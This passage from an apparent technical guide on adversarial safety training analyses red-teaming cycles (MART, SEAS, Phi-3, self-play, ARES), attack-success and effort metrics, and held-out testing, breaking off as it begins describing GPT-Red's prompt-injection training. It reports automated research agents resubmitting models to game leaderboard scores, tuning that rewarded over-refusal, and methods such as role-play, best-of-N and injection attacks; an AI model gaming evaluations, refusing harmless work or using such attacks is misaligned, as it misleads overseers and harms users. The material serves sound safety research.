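The scales differ, so the comparison is rough. Even so, two nearly identical tuning scores went with very different results on the final test.

Much of the improvement in leaderboard rank also seems to have added little safety. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 on Petri, about the same as the top method. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the top method 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each behaviour and don't treat this as a general rule. One of the lowest-ranked deception methods had improved slightly on the tuning benchmarks but scored 8.1 on Petri, which was worse than no training.

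Tuning on one benchmark gave much worse results. In a separate run on prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark that the agents could tune on. It closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). When the researchers repeated this with three jailbreak benchmarks, almost none of the gains carried over from the tuning benchmark to the others. Variety among the tuning benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot, although the researchers still needed the hidden benchmark to find that out.

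Using a single benchmark also rewarded over-refusal. In the run tuned only on HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed 80% of the gap, while those they accepted closed 29%. In the most extreme case in these runs, the model answered 6% of harmless requests; the minimum for acceptance was 58%.

The capability tests were too small to rule out a moderate loss of usefulness. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a method could lose about 11 points before the researchers would reject it.

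Some agents deliberately exploited the luck involved in repeated testing. The researchers checked 1,601 methods and judged that 39 involved cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard. A team can prevent this by allowing one score per model, or by averaging repeated runs instead of keeping the best.

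An earlier Anthropic experiment with automated researchers also produced uneven results on unfamiliar tasks. On a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers, the method that did best on a set of chat tasks scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But here Sonnet 5 was tuning on Petri itself, so the 65% is a validation score. The comparison probably favors the automated method, unless Anthropic also tuned the released model on Petri.

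## Training on a round's data

Once the team has set its test prompts aside, it can train on the rest. If M1 then fails on fewer held-out attacks than M0, the adversarial prompts may be the reason, but better-written responses, a larger dataset or more training could have the same effect. The team can tell these causes apart only if it records how it trained each version.

### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

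If a stronger model writes the demonstrations, such as the safe version of the broker story, M1 partly learns to imitate that model. M1 might have improved just as much from training on the stronger model's responses to ordinary prompts. The team should therefore use the same writer in every round.

Preference training often uses the target's own responses, which means that the target has to produce both a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, describe an automated cycle for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They sampled five responses to each attack and paired safe ones with unsafe ones. If each response independently fails with probability p, the chance of getting at least one of each kind is

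1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

The chance that five sampled responses include both a safe and an unsafe one is 94% when an attack works 50% of the time, but only 23% when it works 5% or 95% of the time. An attack that nearly always works is therefore as likely to drop out of the training data as one that hardly ever does. For the most effective attacks, the team may have to write demonstrations of safe responses instead. Some reinforcement-learning methods have the same problem, because they score each response relative to others for the same prompt.

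### Restarting, continuing and forgetting

Teams commonly make M3 either by continuing from M2 and training on round 3's data, or by going back to M0 and training on the data from all three rounds. Continuing takes much less compute. If each round adds 5,000 examples, ten rounds of continuing use 50,000 training examples in total, while ten restarts use 275,000.

In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow instructions in general. They restarted from the original pretrained model in every round because the latest version might have overfitted and forgotten things. Their model kept improving for ten rounds, whereas earlier methods typically stopped improving after about three. Restarting may explain only part of this, because they also used new prompts in every round and sampled responses from several versions of the model.

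When M3 continues from M2, comparing them shows how further training on round 3's data changed M2. When both start from M0, the comparison shows the effect of adding round 3's data to the collection, but M2 and M3 come from separate training runs, so they will differ partly by chance. Training M2 twice with different random seeds gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference is due to chance.

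Forgetting is mainly a risk of continuing. SEAS continued from the previous version and used new safety data each round, and Diao and colleagues kept every version of their attacker. This is how often each attacker succeeded against each target:

| | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
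| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The top row shows no forgetting, since the initial attacker did worse against each new version. But all four attackers built their prompts from the same collection of examples, so each round probably gave the target more practice against the old attacks. Forgetting is more likely when a new round covers something quite different. The bottom row shows that fixed tests can overstate progress. M3 failed on 7% of the project's test prompts, down from 62% for M0, yet the newest attacker still succeeded 74% of the time.

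The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the earlier rounds' training data into the new data. There is little direct evidence on how much replay is needed in safety training, but a team can test an amount by training two versions of M3 from M2, one on 5,000 new examples and the other on 4,000 new and 1,000 old ones. The team then runs both versions on the test splits from earlier rounds. Both train on the same number of examples, so extra training can't explain a difference in their results.

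### Harmless look-alikes and general tasks

If every prompt about investing in the training data ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse anything about investing. Developers therefore add harmless prompts that resemble attacks, along with ordinary tasks that keep the model useful. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, an automated attack-and-repair system, measured what happened when they left out either kind:

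| Training data | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes refused | Score on a knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 97% | 10% | 56% |
| No look-alikes | 99% | 19% | 54% |
| No general tasks | 96% | 14% | 51% |

When the training mixture left out the look-alikes, attack success was two points lower, but the model refused nearly twice as many harmless prompts. A team that tracked only attack success would have wrongly chosen that mixture.

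Training on general tasks can also make a model less safe. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without ordinary conversations. When they included the conversations, an automatic judge preferred the model's responses to GPT-4o's 38% of the time, up from 21%, but the model also failed on 37% of a set of disguised harmful prompts, up from 27%. If a team changes the proportion of general data between rounds, it could mistake a shift of this size for an effect of the attacks.

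The error can go the other way too. In SEAS, a measure of general ability rose from 4.6 to 13.3 over three rounds of mixed training. A version trained only on instruction-following data scored 13.4, so the rise isn't evidence that safety training made the model more capable.

### Isolating the effect of the adversarial data

To find out what the adversarial prompts contributed, the team needs a control model. It starts from the same version as M1 and trains for the same number of steps, with the same general data, the same number of safety examples and the same response writer. The only difference is that its safety prompts are ordinary harmful requests that nobody wrote to fool a model. A second control trains on general data alone. These results are invented:

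| Model | Failure rate on held-out attacks |
|---|---|
| M0 | 40% |
| Control with general data only | 37% |
| Control with ordinary safety data | 24% |
| M1, with adversarial data | 15% |

M1's failure rate is 25 points below M0's, but the adversarial prompts account for only 9 of those points. Safety data of any kind accounts for 13, and more training accounts for the other 3. Dinan and colleagues included a control of this kind by training models on messages from workers who had no classifier to fool. The team should train each version more than once if possible, because random differences between runs could easily be a few points. If it also searches for the best training recipe for M1, as ReSI does automatically, it should search equally hard for the control's best recipe.

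### MART's four rounds

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) describes one of the early cycles in which a model wrote the attacks. The attacker and the target both started as a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 3,900 general instruction examples. The researchers had about 2,400 attack prompts written by people, and used roughly 1,700 of them to train the attacker to write new prompts with the same topic and style as a given one.

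In each round, the attacker received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones, and the target answered them. Two reward models then scored every answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. If an answer scored badly on safety, its prompt became training data for the attacker. If it scored well on both, it became a demonstration for the target. One flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it did not become a demonstration. In a test of different cut-offs for the two scores, the best pair kept only 272 answers.

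The target model therefore learned mostly from attacks it could already handle. To get enough good answers in the first round, Ge and colleagues also generated some with a safety instruction in the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt. These changes were sensible, but they mean that the four rounds did not all use the same procedure.

SEAS trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers instead. Diao and colleagues reported that after two rounds the SEAS model failed on 11% of their test, compared with 33% for their own version of MART. However, their version showed the attacker three example prompts, and Ge and colleagues had found that showing one worked better.

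MART's own violation rates were as follows:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval, the researchers' test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public attack prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The headline 84.7% fall in violations comes from SafeEval, in the first row, where they fell from about 236 of 752 prompts to 36. SafeEval is a random split of the same human-written prompts that the attacker trained on, and it includes every combination of topic and style. This makes it a fair test of familiar attacks in new words. On Anthropic's prompts, which are more independent, violations fell by 74%.

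A bigger problem is that the safety reward model that chose the training answers also graded the test. When people graded SafeEval, violations fell by just over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model had flagged nearly twice as many answers as people did before the training, and fewer than people did afterwards. Its errors varied with the model it was grading, which was enough to exaggerate the improvement. It also flagged only about half as many answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as people did, and those models had never trained against it, so its undercount after the training doesn't necessarily mean that the target had learned to exploit it.

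Ge and colleagues also tried attackers that did not learn during the cycle. An attacker that only imitated examples found the fewest failures and improved the target the least. Another method, which adds odd strings of characters to harmful requests, worked best in the first round but became less effective once the target had trained on them. It produced only a mediocre improvement on SafeEval. These results are reasonable evidence for updating the attacker. The experiment had no control trained on the same amount of ordinary safety data, so it can't show how much the attacks themselves added.

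Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds. The people who wrote the helpfulness test were told to avoid harmful or adversarial prompts, so this figure probably misses most over-refusal.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a cycle with people in it, which the company used for its small Phi-3 models. Each pass had five stages:

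1. The training team assembled safety data from public datasets and from new examples based on the red team's findings.
2. It mixed these with general data and trained the model on demonstrations and then on preferences.
3. It ran safety and quality tests to choose which candidates to send to the red team.
4. The red team attacked the candidates, using both direct requests and common jailbreaks, in single messages and in longer conversations.
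5. The findings from the tests and attacks decided what the next pass would address.

The red team worked independently of the training team and did not have to use the harm categories in the training data, so it was more likely to find weaknesses that the training team had overlooked. After several passes, Microsoft tested the models on a dataset of the red team's prompts. On average, they gave 75% fewer harmful responses than versions without safety training.

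Microsoft doesn't say whether it kept those prompts out of the training data. The red team was independent, but its findings became training data, so the test may include prompts that the model trained on, or similar ones. The 75% figure is therefore useful evidence that the final models handle the known attacks much better, but it can't show how they would handle new ones.

Microsoft's results also do not show that repeating the cycle was necessary. Microsoft says the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning usually does, but it compares the final models only with models that had no safety training, so the first pass could have produced most of the improvement. To show that repetition helped, Microsoft would have had to publish the score after each pass or compare the final model with one trained on all the data at once.

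The finished models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, a public set of harmless and harmful prompts that resemble each other, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12% of the harmless ones. Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful ones (82%) and only 2% of the harmless ones. Microsoft later tested Phi-3.5-MoE and found that it resisted common jailbreaks but produced harmful content when attackers drew it into role-play over several turns.

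### Training the attacker and defender together

MART and SEAS updated both the attacker and the target model between rounds. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender and learns continuously. OpenAI's GPT-Red also relies on self-play.

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this. The defender tries to maximise a reward, the attacker tries to minimise it, and a plain refusal earns zero. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still led to a negative reward, the attacker would use it, and the defender could then do better by refusing. So no such prompt can exist at an equilibrium, and every response is safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach an equilibrium in practice, and "safe" here means only that the reward model scores the response no lower than a refusal.

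Their experiments include a comparison with training on a fixed set of attacks. These are attack success rates for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with ordinary conversations in both training mixtures:

| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
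| DAN (role-play jailbreaks) | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

On three of the four tests, self-play did better than training on fixed attacks. The defender trained on fixed attacks had scored almost perfectly during training, so its training score was a poor guide to how it would handle other attacks. Self-play used about 50% more training samples, which may explain some of its advantage. The self-play defender accepted 96.9% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 98.8% for the defender trained on fixed attacks.

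The attacker also benefits when the defender changes during training. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender as separate models. It rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one, rather than for any bad response, because the attacker could then succeed by making the defender write gibberish. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame reduced the attack success rate for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.6% to 8.5%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 41.1%.

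It would be easy to credit the trained attacker, but the researchers also tested AdvGame with parts removed:

| Version of AdvGame | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores responses one at a time instead of comparing two | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| Latest weights write the training samples instead of a running average | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% |

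A learning attacker helped, but the last two choices mattered more, and neither involves the attacks. A developer who changed the attacker and the judge in the same round could not tell which change had improved the model.

AdvGame's results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also show how much measured over-refusal can depend on the test. The share of harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on WildJailbreak but rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest.

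### When the reward model shares the target's blind spots

All of these methods need a way to recognise bad responses. Suppose the reward model rates the broker story as harmless because a fictional character gives the advice. The target then gets a high reward for writing such a story, and further training makes it write more of them. If the same reward model is used to measure the failure rate, the measured rate may fall while this happens.

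Liang and colleagues built ARES to find these cases. A third model writes an attack by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and adds one harmful and one safe example response. The target answers the attack, and a separate judge scores the answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores responses too, which gives three kinds of failure:

| Target | Reward model | What ARES repairs |
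|---|---|---|
| Responds safely | Rates the harmful example highly | Reward model |
| Responds harmfully | Gives the response a low score | Target |
| Responds harmfully | Gives the response a high score | Both |

ARES first repairs the reward model by training it to prefer the safe responses, then uses it to train the target, so that the target doesn't learn from the faulty scores. After the repair, the reward model's accuracy on one set of adversarial instructions rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Its accuracy at recognising good answers to harmless prompts fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%.

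The target was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave unsafe responses to 25% of HarmBench prompts before the safety training. The same two-stage repair reduced this to 12% with 10,800 general safety examples, and to 5% with only 4,000 failures that ARES had found. This comparison is close to the control run that the earlier developers lacked. The model refused about the same share of harmless XSTest prompts in both cases, at 9% and 10%.

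Some evidence also suggests that repairing the reward model matters. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the target, using 3,000 successful attacks, it still gave unsafe responses to 14% of HarmBench prompts. The full method reached 9% with 2,000 examples, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

*ARES* reports that 63.5% of its system's attacks exposed a failure before the repair, and only 4.3% did in a second round. This drop is weaker evidence of progress than its size suggests, because the system generated both sets of attacks and the target had just trained on thousands of examples from the same generator. Liang and colleagues think that most of the remaining failures are ambiguous cases, and that removing them would cause a lot of over-refusal. That is plausible, but they base it on reading the failures and did not run further rounds to test it.

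The judge could have blind spots. The target, the reward model, the main attack writer and the judge all came from the Qwen family or were built on it. The judge also both selected the failures and graded the final tests, so a weakness it missed would never reach the repair data or appear in the results. Liang and colleagues checked the judge on 100 responses from the attack phase and found at least 96% agreement with three human experts and an unrelated model, DeepSeek-V3.2. However, a repaired model may fail in ways that those responses did not include.

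## Attacking the new model: success rates and effort

After the team trains M1, attackers try to break it, and the team has to summarize their results as a number. The same results can give very different numbers depending on what counts as an attack.

### What the rate counts

Suppose attackers pursue 100 goals against M1 and make ten attempts at each. Fifty of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and together they achieve 20 of the goals.

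| Rate | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts / all attempts | 5% |
| Per goal | Goals met at least once / all goals | 20% |
| At least one success in k attempts (ASR@k) | Goals met within the first k attempts / all goals | 20% for k = 10 |

ASR@k is the share of goals that a persistent attacker achieves at least once in a fixed number of attempts, k. The per-attempt rate measures how often the model fails under attack, but ASR@k matters more for the most dangerous goals, because one success may be enough.

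The per-attempt rate also depends on when attackers stop. If an attacker meets one goal at the first attempt and moves on, then fails 99 times at another, the combined rate is 1%, even though the attacker met half the goals. Giving every goal the same number of attempts, even after a success, avoids this.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be much lower or higher. If the 100 attempts are ten near-copies of each of ten ideas, and the copies of an idea all work or all fail, the attacker has only ten independent chances and the chance of at least one success drops to about 10%. But attackers also learn from refusals. If the chance per attempt is 1% for the first 50 attempts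 and 5% for the last 50, the chance of at least one success rises to about 95%.

Goals also differ in difficulty. In each row below, the average attempt succeeds 1% of the time:

| Chance of success per attempt | Goals met within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 63% |
| 2% for half the goals, 0% for the rest | 43% |
| 10% for a tenth of the goals, 0% for the rest | 10% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in data from repeated attacks on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all requests usually rose more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success and still failed after thousands of attempts. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, where attacks succeeded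 on every request within the number of attempts allowed.

A team that can make only 100 attempts per goal may still want to predict how many goals 1,000 would achieve. Estimating p for each goal from the 100 attempts and putting it into the formula can underestimate this number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this method with an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals. For GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted that 1,000 attempts would achieve 77% of the goals, but they achieved 93%. The error comes from goals with no successes so far, for which the method estimates p as zero. A goal with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 14% chance of none in 1,000.

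Feng and colleagues' alternative is to fit a curve to the spread of success rates across goals, which leads to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

where n is the number of attempts already made, N is the number of interest, and α comes from the fitted curve. A small α means that many goals are nearly immune, so extra attempts add successes slowly. (The paper says the opposite at one point, but its formula implies this.) If 100 attempts meet 60% of goals and α is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should meet about 84%. For the attack on GPT-4.1-mini this method predicted 89%. Over twelve combinations of attacker, target and judge it was wrong by 1.7 points on average, compared with 12 for the obvious method. It assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent, so it suits a program that keeps sampling, but not a person who learns.

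The number of attempts can even change which attack looks best. In the same experiments, a model trained to write attack suffixes beat the random letter changes when each had one attempt per goal. The letter changes overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had met 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the suffix-writing model.

The ranking of two versions of a target model could likewise reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose attacks on M1 succeed on 20% of attempts at a fifth of the goals and never at the others, whereas attacks on M2 succeed on 1% of attempts at every goal. Training has cut the average success rate per attempt from 4% to 1%. Yet an attacker with 100 attempts per goal achieves about 20% of the goals against M1 and 63% against M2. Reporting ASR@1, ASR@10 and ASR@100 would reveal this, but reporting only one of them might not.

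### What to state with every rate

A report of a success rate should also state the budget, the attacker, the judge and how the team counted attempts. A complete statement might read, "Version 3 of our attacker model met 33% of 200 goals against M2, with up to 20 conversations of five turns per goal, according to version 2 of our judge."

Reporting a success rate without naming the judge can hide a large difference between judges. Feng and colleagues used two judges to score random letter changes against Llama 3.1. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. The methods for measuring and correcting a judge's errors are the same as for any other labels.

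The statement should also include the target's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 chat models at many settings, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. So if a team raises the temperature between rounds, ASR@1 may stay the same while ASR@50 rises.

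Repeating the same request is also a useful baseline attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a small Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests without disguising them. With 50 tries per request at a high temperature, the model gave an apparently forbidden response to 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed and some of the requests were the harmless political ones described earlier. Still, if a sophisticated attack does no better than repetition, its success rate mostly reflects the number of tries it was allowed.

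### Testing every attacker on every model

Even a carefully described rate changes when the attacker does. A team that keeps its old attackers can try each one on each version of the model. In this invented example, each attacker developed its methods against the newest model at the time:

| | M0 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, developed against M0 | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Second attacker, developed against M1 | 55% | 35% | 12% |
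| Third attacker, developed against M2 | 60% | 45% | 33% |

Every attacker does worse on each later model. The third attacker breaks M2 33% of the time and would have broken M0 60% of the time. This improvement is hard to see from the diagonal alone, which holds the success rate of each round's fresh attack. Those rates fall only from 40% to 35% to 33%, which makes it look as if training has nearly stopped working.

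Comparisons along each row show what training achieved, because only the model changes. The bottom row is the strongest evidence, since none of the three models has trained on the third attacker's prompts. It may even understate the progress, because that attacker chose methods that had worked against M2. The fall from 40% to 10% in the top row is weaker evidence, because M1 trained on that attacker's successes.

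Reading down a column shows how the attackers have changed. Their success rate against M0, which never changes, rose from 40% to 60%. Reusing old attackers can make a model look safer than it is. A team that tested M2 only with the first attacker would report a success rate of 8%, but a fresh attacker succeeds four times as often.

The diagonal is still the best of the three readings for estimating the newest model's exposure, since people who attack a released model will study that model. But it is a poor measure of progress because the attacker and the model both change at every step. In the SEAS table, the diagonal ends higher than it starts, even though M3 resisted each of the three older attackers better than any earlier version had.

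Automated attackers make the table easy to fill in, and OpenAI has compared saved checkpoints of GPT-Red with those of its defenders. Human attackers keep learning, so their cells above the diagonal usually have to rely on stored prompts, which can't adapt to the new model's replies. In a gradual attack, the fourth message may make no sense if the third reply is different, so stored conversations make later models look safer than they would against the original attacker. The stored set also has to include failed attempts, or every cell on the diagonal will be 100%.

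### Minutes, queries and money per success

A success rate can stay at 100% while the work behind each success grows from minutes to days. Effort measures record that change:

effort per success = total effort, including failed attempts / number of successes

Effort can be measured in attackers' time, queries to the model, or money. Money is useful for comparing human attackers with automated ones because it can include both wages and computing costs.

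Leaving out failed attempts makes attacks look far too easy. Suppose ten attackers have two hours each. Four succeed after an average of 30 minutes, and six use their full time without success. In total, the group spent 14 hours on four successes, or 3.5 hours per success. Even if nobody succeeds, the team can estimate a minimum for this average. For example, after 100 hours without a success, the team can be 95% confident that the average is at least about 33 hours per success, assuming a constant chance of success per hour.

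Reusing a successful method also makes the average time per success misleadingly low. An attacker may need five hours to discover a method and then use it 19 more times at three minutes each, for an average of about 18 minutes. Counting each prompt family once and reporting the time to the first success separately gives a better idea of how hard the model was to break.

An early example of effort measurement comes from Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their group, Redwood Research, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would pass, sometimes with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier on three kinds of attack: examples that people wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases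 of those, and examples made with the tool. They kept the total amount of training data the same. These were the average times to find a failure:

| | Original classifier | Classifier trained on all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

In both rows, training roughly doubled the time it took to find a failure. An earlier version of the paper described much the same result as a halving of the rate at which contractors found failures. The attackers' tools have to stay the same, because a team that introduced the tool between rounds would compare 20 minutes with 26 and miss most of the improvement.

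In the main comparison, where every contractor had the tool, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier every day, without telling them which, and gave each classifier about the same total attack time. Effort was a much more sensitive measure than random testing. A random sample of 100,033 examples included 2,447 injurious ones, and each classifier missed two or three of these, too small a difference to tell the classifiers apart.

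The researchers also tested the contractors' examples on all four of their classifiers. Later classifiers resisted attacks written for earlier ones, but attacks written for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that the final classifier's remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not fixed.

*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), which Ziegler posted under the username dmz, later gave a less favourable assessment. The project had aimed for a system that never let an injury through, and it had fallen well short. Training had not reduced the failure rate on random examples, and after publication a team member got a glaringly violent passage past the final classifier in about 40 minutes. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks,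 and he regretted the overly positive tone of the original announcement. The doubling is therefore evidence about those contractors and methods, but only weak evidence about other attackers.

Meta's red team for *Llama 2* (2023) included more than 350 people over time. One of two related measures Meta used was the number of prompts per person per hour that obtained a forbidden response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the time per success rose from 33 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. Meta gives no margin of error. It also doesn't say whether the same people attacked each version, so some of the fourfold change could be due to changes in the attackers.

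The other measure was the share of previously successful prompts that a new candidate model rejected, which averaged 90% from one model to the next. Meta also used red-team data for training, so this result mostly confirms that the model learned from attacks it had seen. The hourly count covers the diagonal of the attacker-by-model table, while the rejection share covers old attacks along their rows.

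### Counting failures by severity

All of these measures can improve while the worst failures become more common. Here are invented results for 1,000 attacks on each of two models:

| | Low severity | Medium | High | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 36 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| M2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

The number of failures has halved, but severe failures have gone from one to eight. This could happen if training taught the model to refuse crude requests, which rarely obtained much, and attackers then turned to longer conversations that obtain detailed answers. In tests on financial topics, Dimino and colleagues found that attacks sustained over several turns led to more frequent and more severe disclosures.

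When failures are weighted by severity, the result depends on the weights. Dimino and colleagues weight low, medium and high severity failures at 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With those weights, M1 scores 15 and M2 scores 13.3, so M2 still looks slightly safer. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, M1 scores 166 and M2 scores 848, so M1 looks much safer. Weights of 1/3 and 1 treat three mild failures as equal to one severe one, which may be reasonable for poor investment advice but not for help with a weapon.

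Dimino and colleagues' full score also gives credit for safe alternatives, subtracts points when judges disagree, and reduces the penalty for a harmful answer that carries a disclaimer. A model could therefore improve its score by answering easy attacks more helpfully, even if its harmful answers stayed the same. The discount for disclaimers is also questionable, because Meta's red team found that some intermediate versions of Llama 2 would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it. The number of failures at each level is easier to interpret than any single score, and readers can apply their own weights.

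Meta's red team graded the risk of each conversation on a five-point scale, and raters in the main safety test distinguished severe violations from mild or moderate ones. But the headline violation rate counted all violations equally. The average rating, which Meta also reported, doesn't measure severity alone, because the same scale penalised safe answers for being unhelpful.

More recent work has built severity into the definition of success and then measured the effort needed to reach it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous conversations. Attackers looked for a single method that would get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk only if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail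 that an unprotected model gives. These are the results for three designs:

| Design | Queries by attackers | High-risk attacks found | Queries per high-risk attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

The second design seems twice as hard to break as the first, but with so few successes this is uncertain. If the two were equally vulnerable, attackers would still find two or fewer of the 15 attacks in the second design about a quarter of the time. The time spent also suggests that the second design is harder to break. Four attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions at the required level, after what attackers reported as an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the second design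 did so, after 100 hours.

Comparisons with the two-stage version are harder, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments before testing it. The questions can matter a lot. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced these classifiers, attackers answered the hardest question in only four reports and another in more than 30.

No attacker in the paid programme found a method that got the two-stage version to answer every question in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. The attack hours given in any such report therefore apply only to attackers with similar skills and tools.

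Government testers have also begun to report effort for particular kinds of harm. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government describes this as a change from minutes to several hours. A success rate would not have shown this increase, because AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

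The increase doesn't extend to every kind of request. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers have concentrated on a subset of misuse requests, and breaking a model on others can still take about 10 minutes. The time needed also varied between different companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours. Because effort depends on the kind of request, a team that measures it should report it separately for each category of harm, as it would a success rate.

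## Testing against attacks kept out of training

How hard a model is to break also depends on how closely the test attacks resemble those it trained on. M1 may resist every new version of the broker story and still give share tips to someone who asks in a way that nobody on the team has tried. The tests in this table are in rough order of distance from the training data:

| Test | What is new to the model | Example |
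|---|---|---|
| New prompts of known kinds | The wording | Another story about a broker |
| Stronger attacks from the same attacker | The difficulty | The attacker's most effective stories, after training on its weaker ones |
| Withheld task domain | The setting | The same tricks in a coding tool, after training only on chat |
| Withheld attack method | The tactic | A gradual series of questions, after training only on fiction |
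| Human attackers | The source of the ideas | People who choose their own tactics |
| Adaptive attacks on the finished model | Whatever the attacker finds | Someone who studies M1 and keeps changing the attack until it works |

The order of the rows is approximate, since a person repeating a well-known trick may be easier to resist than a strong automated attack. A good result in one row is weak evidence that the model will do well in the rows below it.

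### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI published results for most of these tests in July 2026, when it described GPT-Red. The work is mainly about prompt injection, both indirect and direct. Indirect injections are hidden in material such as an email or a web page. In a direct injection, the attacker sends the model a message meant to override the developer's instructions.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against several defenders. Each training example works as follows:

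1. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address, and one place to write, such as the body of an email.
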